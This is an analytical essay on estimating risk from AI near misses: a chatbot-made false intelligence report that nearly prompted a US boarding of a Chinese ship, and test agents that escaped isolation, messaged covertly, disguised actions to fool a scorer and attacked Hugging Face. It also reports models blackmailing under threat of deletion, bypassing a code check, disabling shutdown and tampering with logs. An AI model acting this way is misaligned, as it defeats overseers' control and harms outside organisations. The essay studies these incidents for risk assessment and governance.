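In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command reported that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders prepared to intercept it. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the interception.

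CNN made the story public on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), based on the accounts of four anonymous sources. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst also had AI write up this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, which went out to other parts of the military. The familiar format probably made the conclusion look better supported than it was.

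The four sources did not all confirm every detail, and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes enough of CNN's text to show how the sourcing differs from one detail to another.

| Detail | Sources who gave it |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
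| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

Four witnesses provide stronger evidence than one only if they learned of the episode separately. If all four had read the same internal summary, their agreement would show little beyond what the summary contained.

Accounts also differ on the ship's destination. The AFP article in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), notes that CNN did not specify one. But according to *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), in the Chinese-language Global Times (环球时报), the false report described a shipment to Iran. Commanders at war with Iran would have had a much stronger reason to stop a ship bound for it. CNN could not determine the real cargo. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence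 highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026).

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP. Feng's September 20 article quotes Chinese academics but includes no statement from Beijing. The next day, The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* still relied on CNN's sources. Official silence is weak evidence either way, because the Pentagon would have had reason to keep quiet about an embarrassing story if it was true, and it often declines to discuss secret operations even when a story is false.

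### From the report to a war

A war between the United States and China would have needed several more steps. The table starts when aircraft were in the air and officials had not yet found the error. The probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on the rows above it.

| Step | What CNN's sources described | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders prepare to board because of the false report | It happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
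| Nobody finds the error before the boarding | Officials found it | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| The boarding party meets resistance | Nothing | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| American and Chinese forces exchange fire | Nothing | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The fighting grows into a war | Nothing | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The chance of war is about 1 in 6,700 with the middle values, 1 in 2.5 million with the low ones and 1 in 70 with the high ones. The range is so wide because public evidence about the incident covers the preparations and the discovery of the error, while the last three rows depend on general knowledge of how ships' crews, navies and governments behave.

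Three earlier incidents between the US and China help in estimating those rows. In 1993 US officials wrongly claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had misidentified the building, and three Chinese journalists died. In 2001 a Chinese pilot died when his fighter collided with an American spy plane. None of these incidents led to fighting between the two countries, which favours the lower values for the last two steps. But the inspection of the *Yinhe* was negotiated, whereas in 2026 armed troops would have boarded a ship by surprise in a war zone.

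The source who said the report "almost started a war" may have known something that would raise the estimate, such as a Chinese warship nearby. Otherwise, "almost" better describes how close the boarding came to happening. If officials had missed the error and the boarding had gone ahead, the chance of war would still have been only 1 in 2,000, using the middle values. In the terms used for airplanes and reactor faults, the episode was a near miss for an armed boarding and a precursor to a war.

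The table leaves out slower routes to catastrophe. The crew might have let the troops aboard without a struggle, and China might then have seized an American ship in return, starting a crisis that lasted for weeks. According to The Maritime Executive, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident. Such a crisis could have made other accidents in the region more dangerous, so an estimate that considers only a fight on deck may be too low.

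### Whether the check was routine or lucky

The Maritime Executive calls the episode "merely a misuse of resources" because officials caught the error in time. An analyst using the method for reactor faults would still count the chance that the officials' check would fail, based on its usual failure rate, but no public record shows what that rate is.

The check was a strong barrier if officers always trace the evidence back to the original intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, but a weak one if an official just happened to be suspicious that day. Aircraft were already flying when officials found the error, which is concerning because any earlier checks had missed it. Still, a last check just before boarding might have been standard practice.

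CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. Schuler reports that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Even a good check will eventually miss an error if it is used often enough. If checks catch nine errors in ten and ten serious errors reach commanders, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%.

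How much the chatbot added to the danger is a separate question. According to 环球时报, some Chinese social media users accused the US military of blaming AI for its own failings. They pointed out that the United States invaded Iraq on false intelligence about weapons of mass destruction and bombed a Sudanese medicine factory by mistake, long before chatbots. The objection is fair, so an estimate of AI's contribution needs to compare error rates with and without it. For example, if analysts who use a chatbot made an error this serious in 1 report in 5,000, and other analysts in 1 report in 20,000, three-quarters of the chatbot users' errors would be due to the chatbot. If AI also lets analysts write more reports, the total number of errors could rise even if the error rate did not.

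The Pentagon could narrow the estimate most by releasing three things, even with names removed:

- The time at which commanders approved the boarding, and the reason officials looked at the report again.
- The ship's position and destination, and whether Chinese naval forces were near it.
- A count of earlier reports containing serious AI errors, with the stage at which someone caught each one.

The count would give a failure rate for the checks. The ship's position would help estimate the chance of an exchange of fire. Estimating the chance that a clash would become a war would still require judgement about leaders in Washington and Beijing.

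### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer over many steps) has to exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they broke out and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

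METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, investigated independently and published a report in late August. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, said she was surprised that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate that OpenAI had not permitted, and that about 700 of them had worked together on the attack. In less than a week, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files through one channel alone.

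The agents were trying to cheat on the exercises and had already found a general way to get the answers. They expected an automated scorer to check whether they had followed the intended method, so they looked for ways to fool it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment that might help the others.

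The investigators studied activity from July 7 to 13. The volume of messages suggests that the activity went unnoticed, or at least was not stopped, for days. The known harm was a break-in at one company, which is serious but far from a catastrophe. Cotra was mainly concerned about what a later group of agents might do.

### "More than 50% of the way" is a distance

Cotra compared the attack with the cheating that researchers had publicly documented six months earlier. In a typical case, a single agent edited a test so its program would pass, or opened an answer file it was not supposed to see. She saw a large jump in scale, cooperation, deception, and how ambitious and long-running the agents' plans were. She thought another jump of that size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company.

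Her figure is therefore an estimate of how far the incidents went from the earlier cheating toward a takeover, judged mainly by how the agents behaved. It depends on her starting point and how much weight she gave each kind of change. Someone who gave more weight to the power agents would need to defeat a government could put the same incidents at 5% of the way. Neither figure would measure how likely a takeover is.

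The path she described has several further steps. The table sets them beside the evidence.

| Step towards a takeover | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents cooperate against the intentions of the people running them | Happened in July, on a large scale |
| They conceal what they are doing from people | Partial: about 7% of the records studied contained disguised actions, mostly small tests meant to fool the scorer |
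| They establish a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company | None from July; Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of it within six months |
| They weaken the systems meant to find and remove them | Indirect: their efforts against the scorer also affected some logs that the investigators used |
| Newer, more capable models join them instead of exposing them | Indirect: agents continued projects that earlier agents had begun |
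| The company hands over more of its work to them without discovering the problem | None from July |
| Governments and armed forces come to depend on the compromised systems, and the agents use this to take power | Some for growing dependence, none for the rest |

The events in the last five rows would all still have to happen for a takeover. If each had a 90% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of a takeover would be about 59%. At 30% each, it would be about 1 in 400. Both figures are compatible with being more than halfway by Cotra's measure.

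The steps are also unlikely to be independent. A company that failed to notice a hidden group of agents would probably also fail to notice the group interfering with its monitoring. If the chance of a hidden group were 30% and the chance of each later step were 90%, the overall chance would be about 20%, some 80 times higher than if every step had a 30% chance. But a single discovery at any stage might end the process. Anyone making an estimate should therefore look closely at how often a company would find such agents and what it would do next.

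Schuler notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy in January to make the US military an "AI-first" force. The false report about the ship shows that commanders can begin an armed operation because of a chatbot's conclusion, but in that case people checked the conclusion and stopped. Dependence on AI is much less dangerous when such checks remain in place.

As of July 13, the chance that these particular agents would go on to take over was probably tiny. Cotra wrote that they were not trying very hard to be stealthy or playing a long game. They were trying to pass a test, and none of the evidence shows them trying to stay in OpenAI's systems afterwards. The attack was therefore a precursor to a takeover that lacked most of the steps. Cotra argues that the same agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators, and that their successors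 might be.

### What she forecast, and by when

Some readers thought Cotra was forecasting an AI takeover within six months. One listed possible methods, including engineered diseases, robots and nuclear threats, and objected that most would not be available in time. Cotra expanded her explanation on August 30. She forecast that within six months, by around the end of February 2027, agents would probably be capable of setting up a hidden presence inside an AI company. She thought a takeover could follow as companies, and later governments, handed more work to the compromised systems.

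This forecast is easier to test than the 50% figure, but still not easy, because agents could have the ability to hide without using it, and agents that hid successfully would be hard to detect. A company could test the ability by building a copy of its own network, instructing agents to hide there and asking its security staff to find them. If the agents usually stayed hidden, Cotra would be right about capability. The test wouldn't show whether agents would hide without instructions, but the July attack is the best evidence so far that some might.

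### The case for a testing failure

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, calls the episode a foreseeable testing failure. A good deal supports this view. OpenAI gave capable models a hacking exercise in an environment they could escape, and some of Cotra's readers asked why the company had not used machines with no outside connections. Another reader suggested that "rogue" might be the wrong word, since communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer can all help a system complete the task it was set.

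The two views are partly about different things. Newport's explains how the agents got out better than it explains why hundreds of them, once they could communicate, joined a shared project and began to disguise their actions. An engineer could fix the isolation and still want to know what agents with the same tendencies would do somewhere nobody can seal off, such as a company's ordinary network.

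The number of agents may also make the behaviour look more widespread than it was. The 1,200 agents were not independent cases, because one agent's discovery reached the rest through their messages. Chance probably also played a part in the main channel's growth, since Cotra reported that agents had set up another channel five hours earlier and it did not take off. But the investigators found at least six channels. If each had only an independent 20% chance of growing, the chance that at least one would was about 74%, so it would be a mistake to treat the main channel as a fluke that is unlikely to recur.

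The two sides disagree most about whether the behaviour is confined to hacking tests or would also appear in ordinary work. Researchers could find out by giving the same models ordinary assignments where they could cheat together. Suppose that agents with a general tendency to cheat together would do so in 1 trial in 10, and agents without it in 1 trial in 1,000. Fifty trials without any cheating would then favour the view that the behaviour is confined to hacking tests by about 185 to 1.

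That result would be less convincing if the models could recognise a test and behave better during it. If there were a 20% chance that generally inclined models would recognise all 50 trials and behave well, the same clean result would favour Newport's side by only about 5 to 1. Even so, this kind of evidence is not available for the Cuban missile crisis or the Petrov alarm, because nobody can rerun those events with the same officers.

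### The gaps in the record

Others think the public record is too incomplete to support either judgement, and Cotra's account gives some reason to think so. The investigators did not see agents succeed in changing records after the fact, but Cotra could not rule out that they succeeded after July 13. Some of the disguised actions were easy to spot, and better-disguised ones would be harder to find, so 7% may be too low. Agents had also affected parts of the investigators' own logs.

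Gaps like these usually make the danger look smaller, but the way the story reached the public may have made it look larger, because people publish and discuss the most striking findings first. Cotra listed five things she had been wrong about beforehand, and her surprise depends partly on what she had expected. People's feelings about how close something came are a poor guide to its probability, as Dessalles found with lotteries.

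An incomplete record usually still allows an estimate, but the range should be wide. Someone could reasonably put the chance that the July agents would lead directly to a takeover below 1 in 10,000, yet be unable to say, even to within a factor of 100, how much the attack should raise their estimate of takeover risk over the next few years. The first judgement depends on steps the agents never attempted, while OpenAI, Hugging Face or outside researchers could supply the facts needed for the second.

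The most useful evidence would be the time between the first intrusion and the first alert that somebody acted on, and what raised that alert. If it was a routine alarm, the same alarm would probably catch similar attacks. If a member of staff noticed something odd by chance, the next group of agents might go undetected for much longer. Complete logs from after July 13, stored where the agents could not have reached them, would show whether any of the agents kept access or altered their records. Results from other companies' models in the same exercises would show whether the behaviour is specific to OpenAI's training. If it is common, the risk depends on whichever company isolates such tests least securely.

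## Which of these methods work for AI, and how should a warning shot be read?

The estimates for the false ship report and the attack on Hugging Face used event trees with invented probabilities. Reactor engineers can replace many such numbers with measured ones, but AI analysts can do so only for some steps of an incident.

### Event trees for systems that keep changing

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts event trees and fault trees from engineering to AI, where the source of danger is often an ability or tendency of the model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends Bayesian networks for steps that share causes. These are diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events linked to it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), AI risk models in practice usually discuss uncertainty or present several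 scenarios instead of giving explicit probabilities.

A tree for AI is harder to complete than one for a reactor, where someone designed and installed every pump. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged messages in July. They could install software from a shared store, and found they could write to one another by creating folders in it. A tree drawn in June would probably have had no branch for this way of communicating.

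Failure rates also change quickly. To show with 95% confidence that a model breaks a rule in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, a developer needs about 3,000 tasks without a violation. A model can finish those quickly, but the developer may replace it a few months later. An analyst could count each of the old model's tasks as a tenth of a task by the new one. The 3,000 tasks would then show only that the new model breaks the rule in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks, and nobody knows whether a tenth is the right fraction.

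Barriers are less independent when one AI model checks another, and a second reviewer with the same blind spots adds little protection. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so it relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second reviewing agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem.

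### Counting incidents

An analyst adding up AI precursors needs to know how many opportunities there were for one to occur. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count depends on how often people report incidents, how much they use AI and how often that use causes harm. If reports double in a year while use triples, and people still report the same share of incidents, harm per use has fallen by a third.

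Their own example shows how much the counting rule matters. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that these represented 2 harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The 2025 estimate is so much higher because a few of that year's entries each cover many users. The increase was sixfold when counted by entries and at least 5,000-fold when counted by estimated harms.

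Companies do know how many tests they run. TechFeed reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which its models had reached the real systems of three organisations. That is 1 run in 23,500, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 64,000. The rate is also hard to apply elsewhere, because the models got out through a path to the internet that a wrong setting had left open. If that path was open in only 600 of the runs, for example, the rate among those was 1 in 100.

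The other missing number is the value of each incident, which the NRC calculates from its plant models. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They used written reports of real events to rate the harm, and harm that might have followed is harder to judge.

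### Running an incident again

Unlike Stanislav Petrov's decision, an AI agent's near miss can be rerun, which is a large advantage. Engineers who saved the agent's instructions, messages and files can restart it from the same point as often as they like. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the reruns differ, and the share that ends badly is a direct estimate of the chance of a bad outcome from that point. If 30 of 1,000 reruns end with the agent breaking a rule, the chance was about 3%, give or take one percentage point. Restarting from an earlier or later message estimates the chance from that message instead.

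Engineers can also test the effect of changing one thing. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an online essay about such investigations, describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and blackmailed people in 86% of runs. When researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its goals, the blackmail rate fell to 18%. Fifty runs of each version would be enough to show that a difference this large was not due to chance.

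In the essay's case study, researchers gave the model Kimi K2 Thinking a small coding job that a check was blocking because of existing errors in the code. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. This rate fell smoothly when the researchers reduced the number of errors, as expected if the model was avoiding work. The researchers also let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it chose the narrower review no more often after cheating than after doing the job properly. They concluded that the model was avoiding work, but found no substantial evidence that it was knowingly working against its developer. They added that it might have recognised the test.

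A rerun needs a complete record and a working copy of the model, and METR had neither for the July attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI had good reasons to lock away a model that had just broken into another company, but this prevented METR from repeating what the agents had done. METR estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message channel. It did not examine the period from July 13 to 19, when, according to OpenAI, agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained control of the system that held their messages. OpenAI copied those messages on July 20. AI logs can be far more complete than a cockpit recording, but the agents under investigation may be able to alter them.

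Because the roughly 1,200 agents influenced one another, rerunning the whole group once would also give only one result. Reruns cover only the agents' part of the chain, so they can't show how quickly staff at OpenAI or Hugging Face would have noticed on another day.

### Expert odds

Analysts still need experts to estimate the odds of the steps that nobody can rerun. Forecasts about AI can build up a track record if they concern events that will soon be settled, such as whether a company will report another escape within six months. Forecasts of an AI takeover can't be checked that soon, and experts interpret the same incidents differently. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, one expert said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and added that talk of AI going rogue can hide the human decisions behind an incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company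 that studies scheming by AI systems, stressed that agents at several companies had repeatedly taken routes their operators had not authorised. If the first reading is right, better test environments should end the problem, whereas under the second it should reappear elsewhere, so incidents over the next year or two should favour one of them.

### What the rules record

All of these methods depend on someone recording the incident, and many official definitions of an incident leave out near misses. The table follows *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which compares the main definitions.

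| Definition | What counts | Events that harmed nobody |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Included |
| OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries: "incident" | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Left out; a separate category, "hazard", covers potential harm |
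| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Left out |
| California's SB 53: "critical safety incident" | Theft of a model or loss of control over it that kills or injures someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Only the deception clause |
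| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California |

The EU gives companies 2 days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 for any other reportable incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A rule like the EU's would not have covered flight 759 or most of the NRC's precursors. Under California's rule, a company would not have to report the theft of its most powerful model until someone got hurt.

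California's deception clause could cover the July attack, in which agents disguised some of their actions. The clause exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. The company would still have to decide whether the behaviour showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", which experts dispute.

Outsiders may learn little even from the reports that companies do file. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither California nor New York, whose law takes effect in 2027, requires publication, and that the EU's reports go to different authorities with no duty to combine them. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that systems seldom succeed at both punishing mistakes and learning from them. The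 US aviation regulator therefore has NASA, which cannot fine anyone, run its voluntary reporting scheme. But reports alone are not enough, as the 874 about Washington's airport showed.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes defining AI incidents by developers' safety claims, so that near misses would count too. It concedes that this would give developers a reason to claim as little as possible.

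### Severity scales and triggers

Some proposals from 2026 call for action before harm occurs. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) devised eight tests for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. An incident triggers a response immediately if an AI helps someone with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, someone steals a model, or a developer loses control of one. The researchers took the idea of immediate triggers from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Another test groups incidents with the same cause, so that many small harms can count as a large one. The last test is whether a near miss revealed a fault that other systems share.

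They tried the tests on ten cases. Five called for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. They label that plot a near miss, so a scheme that includes a near-miss test can still dismiss a near miss.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, based on seven signs such as deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 involves widespread incidents in real use, three or more signs in one case, concealment and measurable harm. The July attack began in a test, which suggests level 1, but it arguably combined three signs, included concealment and harmed another company. Like the European aviation score, the level depends on the label the scorer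 chooses, and it is not a probability.

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of AI misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It wants companies to log all such incidents and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR says investigators should establish what the agents did and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, then trace the cause to particular training. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. OpenAI gave METR much of this access, but not access to the most important model.

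### How far one incident should move an estimate

This example uses two hypotheses about current AI systems. Under the "dangerous" hypothesis, they have a lasting tendency to work against their operators, which will also appear in ordinary work. Under the "benign" hypothesis, they overreach only when a badly designed test or an impossible task pushes them to. The example starts with someone who is 10% confident in "dangerous". In the table, an incident means a group of agents breaking out of a test and attacking another company within a given year. All the numbers are illustrative.

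| How often benign systems do this | Chance of an incident if dangerous | Chance of an incident if benign | Confidence in "dangerous" after an incident | After a year without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never | 50% | 1% | 85% | 5% |
| Sometimes | 90% | 30% | 25% | 2% |
| Nearly as often as dangerous ones | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |

The same incident can move the same person's estimate from 10% to anywhere between 11% and 85%, depending on how much more often dangerous systems would cause it than benign ones. Even an event that frightens everyone should barely change the estimate if benign systems would have caused it almost as often.

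Some facts about the July attack support the benign hypothesis, and others count against it. The agents were attempting a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be hacked in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks had a strong reason to look for a way to cheat, which makes the attack more likely under the benign hypothesis. But METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assignment. The essay on warning shots lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have benign explanations, such as a model mistaking its situation for an attempt to trick it, which is a reason not to put the benign column near zero. However, the cases were chosen to make this point, so they don't show what share of alarming incidents are harmless.

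Reruns can be more informative than the incident itself. Some models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems stopped doing so once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. Suppose a clearer instruction would end the behaviour in 90% of benign cases and 20% of dangerous ones. Someone who put the chance of a dangerous case at 25% after an incident should then lower it to about 7% if the behaviour stops, and raise it to about 73% if it continues.

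Incidents that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If each incident favours "dangerous" by three to one, as in the middle row, three independent incidents would raise the probability of "dangerous" from 10% to 75%. But all three incidents Anthropic found came from hacking tests with an open path to the internet, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

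### Will warning shots come, and will anyone heed them?

A warning shot is an AI incident that shows a serious danger without causing catastrophic harm. One reason to expect warning shots is that weaker systems will probably misbehave before stronger ones do. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that early warning shots are preferable to later ones because they are easier to control and leave more time to respond.

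Some past accidents drew a quick response. Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, governments had agreed on two treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. The July attack also drew a response, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an online essay. On August 3, leaders of a US House subcommittee summoned OpenAI's chief executive, and 15 state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data.

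That essay also describes earlier incidents that drew little response. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool to do 80% to 90% of the work in several successful operations. Between December and February an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. In April Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages, but the disclosure was deep in a 244-page document. The essay suggests that the July attack got attention partly because the AI companies stressed its importance.

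Future warnings may also be harder to see. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* expects fewer warning shots as systems become more capable, whether or not they have become safer. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page accompanying a book that argues for halting AI development, adds that a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. Discovery can already depend on luck, since *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents hacked another company.

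A disaster may not lead to restrictions if its cause is uncertain. If Anyone Builds It argues that even a small chance that research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments on viruses, yet as of August 2025 they continued largely unrestricted around the world. It also warns that a response can backfire. If a terrorist used AI to create a deadly pathogen, AI companies might argue that they should hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics. But it argues that even a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, if officials who wanted a ban were ready to act. It cites the September 11 attacks as a precedent. Some US officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks as an excuse, although that government was largely unrelated to them.

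Competition may keep companies from slowing down even after a clear warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, where the winner takes nearly everything. In an invented example, a company expects its rival to go ahead regardless. Racing gives it an even chance of a prize worth 100, or 50 on average, and waiting gives it nothing. A catastrophe would hurt both companies equally, whoever caused it. If the risk is the same whether or not the company races, a warning shot that makes the catastrophe look worse lowers the value of racing and waiting by the same amount, so the company still races. If the company thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the warning is a reason to hurry.

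This result depends on the rival going ahead anyway. Liability rules, or an agreement each side could check, would change the calculation, and according to the paper, a severe enough warning shot might bring them about. Chernobyl led to treaties partly because the fallout crossed borders and clearly came from one reactor, and because an international nuclear agency already existed to draft them. Three Mile Island released little radiation and mainly led to reforms within the United States. The causes of AI incidents are usually more disputed than Chernobyl's were, and no international body has comparable authority over AI, so a warning shot today would be more likely to produce letters and national rules than a treaty.
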